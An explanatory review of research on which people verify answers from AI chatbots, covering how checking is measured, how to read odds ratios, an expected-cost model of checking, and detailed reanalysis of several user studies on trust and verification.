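# Which Users Check What Language Models Tell Them

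## What counts as checking an AI answer, and how can a trait predict it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, generate text in reply to requests. People use them to look up facts, draft documents, write code and get advice. The models can produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, that read as smoothly as true ones. People who rely on these statements bear the consequences. For example, courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed citations invented by AI (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*).

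In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. Researchers have begun to study whether checking is related to characteristics such as trust in AI, confidence in one's own ability, knowledge of the subject, understanding of AI, enjoyment of thinking, and length of use. Blanchard and colleagues describe the evidence on stable individual differences as limited.

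Verification, or checking, is anything a user does to find out whether an AI answer is right before relying on it, such as opening a source, redoing a calculation or running code. Blanchard and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for checking a response against one or more other sources. This is external checking, which consults something other than the answer and the user's own knowledge or reasoning, such as a website, a manual or a colleague. An accountant who reworks a sum mentally has verified it without external checking.

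### Checking, checking well and overriding

Suppose a chatbot tells three residents that a parking permit costs £40, but the council has raised the price to £55. Anna looks it up, finds an old forum post that also gives £40, and budgets that amount. She checked the answer, but badly. Ben once worked in the permit office and has the skill to find the current price in seconds, but he doesn't look. Carla never believes chatbots and guesses £60. She overrode the answer, meaning that her final answer differs from the AI's, but she didn't check anything and is also wrong.

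Anna and Ben both show overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer, but only one of them failed to check. If the chatbot had been right, a user who checked carefully would have accepted its answer instead of overriding it.

Real participants produce the same mismatches. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of those answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing between two options. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got 50% right, the average score expected from guessing.

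Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), attempted verification, successful verification, and reliance, and complain that studies often conflate them. All 18 studies in their overview table examine reliance, but only six examine verification. So much of the supposed evidence about who checks AI answers actually shows who ends up accepting wrong ones.

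### How researchers measure checking

The easiest way to measure checking is to ask people about it, but survey questions differ widely. *Alignment Debt* (2025) classifies respondents as verifiers if they reported cross-checking AI output with at least one external source, and also counts how many different sources they used. On the yes-or-no measure, someone who looked something up occasionally scores the same as someone who checks every answer. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked knowledge workers whether they had thought critically during a task, which includes setting goals and rewording prompts as well as checking. Skill at checking is even harder to measure by survey. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, relies on people's own ratings of their ability to verify. The paper calls this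 a critical limitation and suggests a more objective test, in which researchers give participants deliberately wrong AI solutions and see whether they find the errors.

A second source of data is the computer log. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded clicks on links and searches, and asked participants which sources they had used. The two measures can differ. In the group that saw plain AI answers, participants reported using internet search on roughly half of the questions, while the logs recorded a search on 34%. Neither figure is necessarily correct. A log misses a search in another browser window, a question to a colleague, or mental arithmetic. It also counts a glance at a page the same as a close reading. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked page visits with a browser extension, which showed what participants opened but not what they read. People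 willing to install such an extension may also be unusual.

Experimenters can also plant errors and record who rejects them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with a chatbot whose hidden instructions made it answer some questions wrongly. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, this method clearly shows overreliance, but it doesn't show why a participant rejected an error. They may have checked, known the answer beforehand, or guessed, and with two options to choose from, someone who only guesses will reject half of the planted errors on average. The measure also misses everyone who checks a correct answer and rightly keeps it.

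More detailed records of behavior may narrow the gap. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who logged how 77 people worked with a model whose replies included plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task. Such logs show some of the process, but they take more work to collect and interpret than a yes-or-no answer.

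### Traits, task beliefs and passing states

A trait is a characteristic that a person carries from one situation to the next. Need for cognition, for example, is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. General trust in AI is a similarly lasting tendency to believe AI systems across tasks, though experience can change it. A belief about one task applies more narrowly, since the same person may think a chatbot is excellent at translating a menu and useless at tax law. A momentary state, such as being tired or late for a train, may last only an hour.

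In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, participants who saw plain answers rated their confidence in the AI at 4.20 out of 5 on average when its answer was right and 2.80 when it was wrong. A trait score collected once per person cannot account for such a large change within a single session, because the score is the same for every question. Traits can explain why one user checks more than another, but explaining why the same user checks one answer and not the last requires something that varies between answers.

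A correlation between a trait and checking does not show that the trait causes the checking. Suppose people who trust AI less check it more. Distrust may lead them to check, but checking also turns up errors, which lower trust. A third factor may also produce both, such as a hospital job that teaches staff to be wary of software and requires them to confirm every dose. Measuring trust after the task can make the cause even harder to identify. Yazan and colleagues collected their trust ratings after participants had already dealt with the chatbot's mistakes.

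Trust and checking may well influence each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who learn the truth about an AI's answer only when they verify it. If they accept it unchecked, they get a weaker and more favorable signal, so a user who stops checking sees fewer reasons to start again. This is a plausible assumption of the simulation, not an observation of people, and it would leave trust and checking correlated whichever came first.

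Random assignment is the usual way to rule out other causes, but it works only for some predictors. An experimenter can randomly assign people to higher pay or harder questions, but not to a personality or ten years of medical training. A longitudinal study, which measures the same people more than once, can show whether a change in trust came before a change in checking, but it cannot rule out that something else caused both changes.

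The choice of participants also limits which traits a study can test. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited only people with a degree and some experience of language models, and excluded medical workers. That was sensible for their purpose, but we can learn little about medical expertise from such a sample.

### How to read an odds ratio

Where the outcome is yes or no (the person checked, or did not), researchers mostly use logistic regression. It works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 59% chance of checking corresponds to odds of 0.59/0.41, or 1.44. With one predictor, the model is

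ln(odds of checking) = a + b × trait score

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rise of one unit in the trait score adds b, the coefficient, to the log-odds. Raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power b turns the coefficient into an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change. A coefficient of −0.69 gives an odds ratio of about 0.50, which halves the odds. A coefficient of zero gives an odds ratio of 1 and means no change.

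Halving the odds lowers the probability by less than half, and the size of the fall depends on the baseline. Readers can therefore learn little from an odds ratio without a baseline about how many people behave differently. If the baseline is 59%, the share of tasks for which Lee and colleagues' respondents reported thinking critically, halving the odds from 1.44 to 0.72 lowers the probability to 42% (0.72 divided by 1.72), a fall of 17 percentage points. If the baseline is 10%, the same odds ratio lowers the probability to 5.3%, a fall of less than five points.

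The size of an odds ratio also depends on the unit used to measure the trait. If the odds ratio of 0.50 applies to one point on a five-point scale, moving from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies the odds by 0.50 four times, leaving a sixteenth of the original odds. Many studies instead measure traits in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average score). Lee and colleagues use both units in one model, so readers can't directly compare the sizes of their coefficients.

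In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw a separate uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning clicked links on an estimated 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores. The odds ratio was 0.42. Applying that ratio by hand to 55.7% gives about 35%, which is close to the estimate. In another group, which saw uncertainty marked word by word, agreement with the AI was 73.0%, compared with 67.4%, and the odds ratio was 1.62. Here the hand calculation gives 77%, which is too high. In their model, the odds ratio describes a change from each participant's own baseline. When people almost always or almost never agree with the AI, their rates can't change much, which tends to make the shift in the group average smaller.

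### An expected-cost rule

Checking takes time, and not every answer deserves it. A simple way to organize the possible influences is to compare the expected cost of checking with that of not checking. Let p be the chance, as the user sees it, that the answer is wrong. Let d be the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of the check. A user who does not check expects to lose p × L. A user who checks pays c for certain, and still loses L when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, an expected p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

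p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, an uncaught error would waste an hour, and the check catches 80% of errors. Checking is then worthwhile for anyone who thinks p, the chance of error, is above 2/(0.8 × 60), or about 4.2%. For a user whose checks catch only 40% of errors, the threshold doubles to 8.3%. If the error would waste only 2 minutes, checking is never worthwhile, because even when an error is certain, the check saves just 1.6 minutes on average.

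The rule is a way to sort ideas, and it doesn't assume that users do this arithmetic. It leaves out the effort of fixing an error after finding it, and the possibility that a bad check leads someone to reject a right answer.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of going along with the AI. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers when its explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more. This suggests that they checked more, though the experiments didn't measure checking directly. Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than a survey can offer. However, the experiments concern effort and rewards, and the paper's predictions are for people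 in aggregate. It notes that individuals perceive the effort and benefits differently.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) formalize the idea more fully. In their model, a worker's gain from checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, the chance that the worker's effort exposes the error, and the value of redoing the task minus the work involved. The effort of checking is then subtracted from that gain. They prove that tiny differences in checking ability can move workers between doing a task by hand, delegating it with checks, and delegating it without. If anything like this holds outside the model, a trait that varies smoothly across people need not produce smooth differences in behavior. Biswas's simulation likewise treats belief about the AI, skill at verifying and the effort of verifying as separate quantities.

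Users' own accounts give some support to the L term. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they decided whether to verify an answer based on the expected consequences of an error, and 38.9% of people surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. But stakes depend mostly on the task, so the personal characteristics more plausibly affect the other three terms, in the ways set out below. These are guesses to be tested against the evidence.

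| Characteristic | Term it might move | Expected effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| General trust in AI | Lowers p across tasks | Less |
| Confidence in the AI (how able the user thinks it is at this task) | Lowers p for this task | Less |
| Self-confidence (how able users think they are at this task without AI) | Lowers c, if redoing the work feels easy | More |
| Confidence in evaluation (how able users think they are to judge the AI's output on this task) | Raises d as the user sees it | More |
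| Domain expertise (knowledge of the subject) | Raises d and lowers c; may move p either way | Probably more |
| AI literacy (understanding of how AI works, where it fails and how to use it) | Brings p closer to the real error rate; may raise d | Either |
| Need for cognition | Lowers c, because effort is less unpleasant | More |
| Length of use | Moves p up or down with experience | Either |

Checking can be hard to predict from domain expertise. An expert who finds the AI reliable in her field has a low p and may stop looking things up. She may also recognize a wrong figure at a glance, a check that takes almost no effort and doesn't appear in a browser log.

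## Do some people check every answer and others none?

Traits can explain checking only to the extent that some people check more than others. If everyone checked about half of the answers they got, and the task alone decided which half, a trust questionnaire could not predict who checks more. Yazan and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of how much people differ, logging the web pages that 199 people opened while answering six questions with a chatbot's help.

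### Six questions and a browser log

Each question had four answer options and was about an obscure fact, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil, or which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. Participants saw each question alongside an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer was right on three questions and wrong on three, chosen at random. Participants could write to the chatbot, click a button that opened a Google search for the question, or use any other source. They earned £12.50 an hour plus an accuracy bonus of £0.10 a question.

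The browser extension recorded AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI-written search summaries, separately from all other pages. Those other pages included ordinary search results, so a single click on the search button counted as visiting a non-AI page.

Most participants opened a non-AI page either on all six questions or on none. Of the 199, 82 opened one on all six, 63 on none, and 54 on some but not others. On any one question, about 55% of participants opened a non-AI page. If everyone had had the same independent 55% chance on every question, five or six people would have opened one on all six and about two on none.

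The count of 63 may be too low. Yazan and colleagues started with 231 participants and removed those who seemed careless, either because they agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, or because they gave nearly identical ratings throughout and consulted nothing. Some of the people removed were probably real users who never check. The extension also put many people off, and most of those who opened the survey left after the introduction. It is hard to say whether those who stayed check more or less than others.

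### How much of the variation lies between people

To separate people from questions, Yazan and colleagues used a logistic regression that gives every participant and every question its own baseline:

ln(odds of opening a non-AI page) = a + b × predictors + participant's baseline + question's baseline

Some participants were far more likely than others to open a page (the variance of participants' baselines was 28.50), but visits did not differ noticeably between questions (the variance of questions' baselines was 0.00).

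A third source of variation is whatever makes the same person open a page for one question and not for another, once the model has accounted for the predictors. Logistic models fix this at π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. The share of the variation that lies between people is then

28.50 / (28.50 + 0.00 + 3.29) ≈ 0.90

Medical researchers use the same formula. For example, *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses it to calculate the share of variation in test results that is between areas.

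*A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* describes another measure of the gap, the median odds ratio. It compares random pairs of participants with the same trust, literacy and other measured characteristics, dividing the higher odds of opening a page by the lower. With a variance of 28.50, the median ratio is about 160.

These figures are less precise than they look. Someone who opens a page for 90% of such questions has a 53% chance of doing so six times out of six, so six questions are too few to distinguish people who usually check from people who always do. The estimates therefore also rely on the statistical model's assumption that people's baselines follow a bell curve. The share of variation that is between people also depends on the scale. For the yes-or-no outcomes themselves, the counts above put it between about two-thirds and four-fifths, depending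 on how often the 54 people in the middle opened a page. Either way, most of the variation in this experiment was between people.

The 90% is also an upper limit on how much traits could explain, because it includes everything that stays constant for one person during one session. A participant who was in a hurry that afternoon, or who took the search button as an instruction to search, would behave the same way on all six questions.

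### Who opened a page

The table gives the predictors for three kinds of behavior. Each coefficient is the change in log-odds when a predictor rises by one standard deviation (for the ratings and the question's position) or changes from no to yes (for answer right, first answer right and warm chatbot). The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the predictor had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

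| Predictor | Opened a non-AI page | Opened another AI source | Wrote to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in chatbots | −2.72 (<0.001) | −1.18 (0.003) | 0.99 (0.032) |
| Chatbot literacy | 0.58 (0.201) | 0.39 (0.317) | 0.35 (0.425) |
| Believed difficulty for the chatbot | 0.41 (0.007) | 0.20 (0.159) | 0.23 (0.100) |
| Familiarity with the topic | −0.29 (0.116) | −0.28 (0.193) | −0.11 (0.534) |
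| Chatbot's answer was right | 0.02 (0.922) | −0.13 (0.592) | −0.20 (0.408) |
| Chatbot's first answer was right | 1.54 (0.080) | 0.56 (0.465) | 1.07 (0.209) |
| Warm chatbot | −0.59 (0.502) | 0.24 (0.751) | −0.72 (0.388) |
| Question's position in the sequence | 0.07 (0.560) | 0.04 (0.762) | −0.44 (<0.001) |
| Participant variance | 28.50 | 22.87 | 21.10 |
| Question variance | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

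Trust in chatbots was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted whether people opened a page. Yazan and colleagues measured it by asking participants to rate four statements, such as "I can trust AI chatbots", on a seven-point scale. People with higher trust opened fewer outside sources of both kinds and wrote to the chatbot more, tending to ask it again if they wanted a second opinion.

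The study measured chatbot literacy by asking participants to rate how well they knew seven terms, including "token", "hallucination" and "transformer". Literacy did not significantly predict page visits, but the estimate's standard error was 0.46, so the data are compatible with anything from a small negative effect to a substantial positive one. The same caution applies to familiarity with the topic.

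Participants' behavior was not completely fixed, since they opened non-AI pages more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. But they were no more likely to look something up when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (0.02).

Trust also leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Its coefficient of −2.72 per standard deviation adds 2.72², or 7.4, to the variance between people, about a fifth of the total of 35.9. The remaining 28.50 is the variance left after the model accounts for trust and the other predictors.

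### Why the trust coefficient looks bigger than it is

A coefficient of −2.72 corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.066. If we applied that ratio directly to the overall rate of 55%, one standard deviation more trust (1.15 points on the seven-point scale) would cut the share of people opening a page to about 7%, which is far too large a fall.

The trust coefficient describes the effect on a person with a given baseline, and most participants' baselines made them either very likely or very unlikely to open a page. The model's intercept of 0.46 gives a participant with an average baseline a 61% chance of opening a page, and one standard deviation more trust lowers that to 9%. For someone whose baseline is one standard deviation above average, the same increase in trust lowers the chance only from 99.7% to 95.6%. For someone one standard deviation below average, the chance is already 0.8% and can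 hardly fall further. The effect averaged over all participants is therefore much smaller than the effect on a participant with an average baseline.

This happens whenever a logistic model gives each person a separate baseline. *Use of a health information exchange system*, a study of emergency care for children, gives the same warning about its own coefficients, and notes that the reduction depends on the variance of the baselines. A standard approximation divides the coefficient by the square root of 1 + 0.346 × variance:

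−2.72 / √(1 + 0.346 × 28.50) = −2.72 / 3.30 ≈ −0.83

The odds ratio is then about 0.44, with a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.59 based on the standard error of the trust coefficient, with the variance held at 28.50. If 55% of people at one level of trust open a page, about 35% would do so at a level one standard deviation higher. This difference of 20 percentage points is still large for a four-item questionnaire, and it is the figure to compare with other studies because most of them report averages over people.

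### What the checking achieved

People who opened more non-AI pages did not get more answers right. The next table shows what predicted a correct final answer, separately for questions the chatbot got right and questions it got wrong.

| Predictor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of non-AI pages | −0.14 (0.430) | 0.08 (0.585) |
| Number of AI sources | 0.53 (0.019) | 0.11 (0.329) |
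| Messages to the chatbot | 0.17 (0.280) | 0.22 (0.112) |
| General trust in chatbots | 0.54 (0.005) | −0.37 (0.028) |
| Chatbot literacy | −0.15 (0.402) | 0.41 (0.012) |
| Believed difficulty for the chatbot | −1.55 (<0.001) | 0.91 (<0.001) |
| Familiarity with the topic | 0.35 (0.037) | −0.45 (0.005) |
| Confidence in the final answer | 0.06 (0.726) | 0.38 (0.012) |
| Warm chatbot | 0.66 (0.057) | −0.29 (0.347) |
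| Question's position in the sequence | −0.03 (0.814) | 0.25 (0.084) |
| Chatbot's first answer was right | −0.20 (0.572) | 0.34 (0.288) |

The choice of questions probably explains much of why opening web pages showed no benefit. Yazan and colleagues deliberately wrote questions on which web sources conflict, and for the chatbot's wrong answers they chose the most common misleading ones in the search results. For instance, the correct answer to the biodiversity question is Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, and a participant who opened Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries would have found a higher figure for Venezuela. The first page opened would often reveal a wrong opening time or a made-up citation, so the null result may not apply to such mistakes. People may also open more pages when they are struggling with a question, which would hide some of the benefit.

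In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than those who used fewer (0.29, p < 0.001), but the same person did no better on questions where they used more than usual (0.00, p = 0.978). This gives little support to the paper's suggestion of checking with a second AI tool as an alternative to web search. More capable searchers may also happen to use more AI sources.

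Several predictors change sign between the columns. Participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if trusting people agree more. Chatbot literacy helped only when the chatbot was wrong. Literate participants did not open significantly more pages, so they may have been better at judging what they found or have known more to begin with. The warm chatbot, which used emojis and called questions "amazing", had no detectable effect on whether people looked things up, but made them more likely to agree with a wrong answer (0.72, p = 0.030).

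### Is checking a habit?

Yazan and colleagues conclude that some users check answers whatever the context, while others trust chatbots by default. Their data show that people were consistent across six questions in one session, which took about 20 minutes on average. Establishing that these are habits would require seeing the same behavior over a longer period and in other kinds of task.

The design encouraged consistency. All six questions were factual puzzles of the same type, with the same small reward and search button. If the likelihood of an error, the chance of catching it, the loss and the effort hardly change from one question to the next, a user who applies the expected-cost rule afresh each time will make the same decision six times. That person might still ignore a doubtful fact about forests but look up the dose of a medicine.

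Participants' own descriptions fit this reading better than the idea of a fixed habit. Yazan and colleagues asked the 199 participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and 115 described checking under certain conditions, for example when an answer sounded wrong. Only 33 said they always checked, although 82 had opened a non-AI page every time. The other 51 did not mention checking.

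The role of trust is also less certain than the paper's term "prior trust" implies. Participants rated their trust only after the task, so some of the −2.72 could be an effect of checking on trust.

Surveys about everyday use show a very different distribution. *When Should I Trust This?*, published in October 2026, reports a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Some 94.7% said they checked some of the time, while only 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common reasons for checking were to confirm the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to confirm them before passing information on (52.2%). The second reason, at least, depends more on the occasion than on the person.

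These numbers probably overstate how much people resemble one another. Respondents reported how often they took each of seven steps, including looking for more information online, comparing several chatbots and talking to an expert. Someone who opens a source for every answer but never asks a friend may not have counted as always checking, and someone who once asked a friend may have counted as checking sometimes. On a separate five-point item about often double-checking AI answers, the average was 3.41 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Responses varied a fair amount, but if respondents had split into two groups at the ends of the scale, the standard deviation would have been close to 2.

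In other polls, many more people say they rarely check. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% said they checked chatbot answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports a poll of 2,127 American adults by the firm Clear Spark Digital, in which 17% said they checked consistently. In that poll, 41% of AI users said they verified answers by asking the same tool a follow-up question, which many researchers would not count as checking.

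Even within one country, survey results seem to depend heavily on the wording of the question. dpa-AFX (2025) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 27% of German respondents said they cross-checked texts, images or translations made by AI. Less than a year later, *Internet-Suche im Wandel* (2025), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, put the share who check the results of AI searches at 57%. Habits are unlikely to have changed so much in that time. The surveys asked about different uses, and people may well check a fact more readily than a translation, so a single percentage can't measure how many people are "checkers".

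People also seem able to change how much they check. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) followed 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A browser extension sent each chatbot reply to a second AI model, which looked for problems such as overconfidence and possible hallucinations. In the first week the extension recorded these warnings without showing them, and in the second it displayed them beneath the reply. Two to three weeks after the study, the researchers asked participants how they now used chatbots without the tool. Twenty-six said they verified answers more than before the study, 17 said about the same amount, and two said less.

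The study's other measurements give less reason to expect a lasting change. Participants reported using all five checking practices in the questionnaire less often during the week with visible warnings than in the week before, though only the fall in seeking alternative viewpoints (0.71 points on a five-point scale) was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some participants felt reassured when no warning appeared, which may have made checking seem less necessary.

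People's behavior in the chat logs changed little. Elangovan and colleagues counted how often people responded to a flagged reply by asking for sources, checking a claim or challenging the chatbot. The share rose from 8.7% when the warnings were hidden to 10.8% when they were visible, but the difference across participants was not significant (p = 0.321). The logs cover only what people typed to the chatbot, so they would not include a search in another tab. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just spent two weeks with a safety tool may feel they ought to say they check more.

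The follow-up shows that people check selectively. Those who reported more checking mostly described checking questionable claims and medical, financial or technical information. Many of the 17 who reported no change said they already checked answers before the study. One participant said that without the tool, "I sometimes don't think to check." For this person at least, the obstacle was remembering to check, not a settled habit or a decision that checking wasn't worth the effort.

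These studies make it likely that people differ a lot in how readily they check a given kind of answer, and that most people's checking also depends on the subject and the stakes. It is not known how much of the difference between people is a lasting trait. To find out, researchers would have to log whether the same people check answers on different kinds of task, some weeks apart.

### Age, gender, education and country

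Demographics might explain some of the differences between people, and the clearest figures are for countries. In the EY survey, dpa-AFX reports, 42% of respondents in South Korea and 40% in China and India said they checked AI output, compared with 23% in France and Sweden and an average of 31%. But nationality is a weak guide to what an individual does. In a sample drawn equally from South Korea and France, it would account for about 4% of the variation in who reports checking. People in different countries may also use AI for different things, or answer surveys differently.

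There is less evidence on age, gender, education and occupation, because surveys more often break down who uses AI than who checks its answers. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, an American research organization, found that 67% of men and 58% of women used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, and that use rises with education. Bitkom found that two-thirds of internet users aged 16 to 29 at least sometimes used an AI chat in place of a search engine, compared with half of internet users overall. These gaps make it harder to compare how often different groups check. If fewer women than men use AI, the women who do may be less typical of their gender than the men who do, so a difference in checking could reflect who took up AI.

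Studies of checking have mostly not addressed this question. *When Should I Trust This?* recorded age, gender and education but gives checking figures only for the sample as a whole. Lee and colleagues found no significant demographic differences in knowledge workers' self-reported critical thinking, though critical thinking is broader than checking.

Yazan and colleagues had data on the age (19 to 78) and education of their participants but left both out of their models of logged behavior, partly because age was correlated with chatbot literacy (−0.20) and with education (0.19). These correlations are weak. Age accounts for only about 4% of the variation in literacy, so the models could have included both. The models also leave out gender, so any effect of age, education or gender on opening a page is still part of the unexplained 28.50.

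## Do people who trust AI more check its output less?

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer web pages, but all six questions were the same kind of puzzle. Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, asked about a wider range of tasks and measured both people's general trust in AI and their confidence in it on each task.

### Critical thinking in 936 work tasks

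Lee and colleagues recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks, ideally one where the AI created something, one where it supplied or processed information, and one where it gave advice. One nurse, for example, asked ChatGPT for a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients and checked it against her hospital's guidelines. The researchers removed vague and duplicate examples, which left 936.

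For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated their confidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), in the AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the AI's output. At the end, they answered six questions about their general trust in generative AI and filled in a questionnaire on how much they tend to reflect on their work.

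Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples (59%). The table shows what predicted these reports in a logistic regression that gives each participant a separate baseline.

| Predictor | Unit | Coefficient | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | One point out of five | −0.69 | 0.50 | <0.001 |
| Self-confidence | One point out of five | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.026 |
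| Confidence in evaluation | One point out of five | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.046 |
| Tendency to reflect on work | One standard deviation | 0.52 | 1.68 | <0.001 |
| General trust in AI | One standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.967 |

For each extra point of confidence in the AI, a participant's odds of reporting critical thinking were half as high. The odds were 30% higher for each extra point of self-confidence and 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluation. The result for tendency to reflect may be partly due to the similarity of the questions, since people who say they usually reflect on their work are likely to say they did so on a given task.

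Lee and colleagues tested 98 predictors across this model and six related ones. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of the 98 would look significant by chance even if none had any effect, so the researchers adjusted the p-values for this. The result for confidence in evaluation was only just significant after the adjustment.

Task type, gender, age and an occupation's risk of automation were not significant. We can conclude little about older workers from the age result, because only seven participants were 55 or over. The estimate for them (−0.96) was large but very uncertain.

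### How much difference confidence makes

Consider a worker with a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking on some task. The log-odds are ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.364. If the worker's confidence in the AI were two points higher, the log-odds would be

0.364 − 2 × 0.69 = −1.016

which is a probability of about 27%. Now suppose that self-confidence and confidence in evaluation were also two points higher:

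−1.016 + 2 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.31 = 0.124

This brings the probability back only to about 53%. In this model, a worker whose confidence in everything, including the AI, rises by the same amount is slightly less likely to report critical thinking.

These figures are approximate because the 59% is a group average, while the coefficients describe a change from one person's baseline. Lee and colleagues report an R² of 0.43 for the model. If this is the share of variation that the predictors and the baselines explain together, the variance of the baselines is at most about 2.5. Applying the correction from the previous section with that variance gives 34% instead of 27%, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

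A variance of 2.5 is also far below the 28.50 in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. At that variance, differences between people would account for at most 43% of the unexplained variation, compared with 90% for page visits. The gap makes sense because Lee and colleagues deliberately asked each person for three different kinds of task.

### General trust and confidence in the AI

In this study, people with high general trust in AI were no less likely to report critical thinking than people with low general trust who gave the same confidence ratings. The coefficient for general trust was almost exactly zero. The abstract highlights confidence in the AI and leaves out general trust, so readers could easily assume that people who trust AI think less critically.

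Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence and critical thinking both vary from task to task, so the confidence ratings for each task may already capture what general trust would explain. Someone who trusts AI in general will probably rate it more capable at most tasks. If general trust discourages critical thinking by raising those ratings, it will appear to have no effect in a model that compares people with the same ratings. All seven of the paper's models include the ratings, so they can't show the overall effect of general trust.

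This explanation doesn't fit every study. Yazan and colleagues' model also included a belief about the task, how hard each question was for the chatbot, and general trust still strongly predicted page visits. Their participants may have relied on their general opinion of chatbots because both the questions and the chatbot were unfamiliar. Workers describing their own jobs could draw on experience with the task.

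People with more general trust in AI tended to think they had spent less effort. Lee and colleagues asked participants to compare the effort of six kinds of thinking with and without AI, on a scale from −2 (much less with AI) to +2 (much more). Each additional standard deviation of general trust predicted a rating 0.24 points lower for evaluating and checking quality (p < 0.001). General trust also predicted lower ratings for recalling information, applying knowledge and analyzing a problem. Each additional point of confidence in the AI predicted a rating 0.23 points lower for evaluating.

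Lower effort ratings could mean that trusting people find evaluation easier, or that they do less of it. Lee and colleagues favor the second explanation, suggesting that these users "underinvest in critical thinking". We can't tell from the ratings which is right, and some participants seem to have confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task. A user might say that evaluating an email took "much less effort" because the AI wrote it quickly.

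Other surveys also suggest that general trust is a poor guide to what people believe about a particular answer. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 UK students and found that trust was highest for coding and summarizing and lowest for entertainment and generating citations. A student who trusts ChatGPT with code but not with references might report moderate trust when asked a general question, and that answer would not reflect what they believe about either task.

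General trust may also partly measure enthusiasm, and people can find a tool very useful while knowing that it gets dates wrong. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Respondents who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of high trust in its results as those who considered it not useful. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 54, but even the low end is a strong relationship.

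### Critical thinking is broader than checking

The main weakness of Lee and colleagues' study as evidence about verification is that its outcome includes activities other than checking the AI's output. When the 319 participants described what they had done, 114 mentioned comparing the AI's answer with external sources, and 23 mentioned examining sources the AI had cited. Others described running code to see if it worked, which is also verification. But 30 described writing or revising prompts, and 45 described changing the style of the output.

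Confidence may affect these activities differently. A writer who is confident in her style may rewrite more of a chatbot's text without checking more of its claims. The coefficient of −0.69 could therefore be too large or too small for verification alone.

All the answers are also self-reports. Before the survey questions, Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code and checking the tone of an email. This helped people recognize the behavior, but it may have encouraged them to say they had done it. Any such bias would probably affect the 59% more than the coefficients, unless the examples influenced confident and unconfident people differently.

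The coefficient for confidence in the AI also combines differences between tasks that the same worker described with differences between workers. Each worker might think less critically on tasks that suit the AI, or workers who rate AI highly on everything might think less critically on everything. Separating these two effects would require entering each worker's average rating and the deviations from it as different predictors. Each participant also took the survey only once, so the data can't show whether a change in confidence comes before a change in behavior.

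### Other surveys of students and workers

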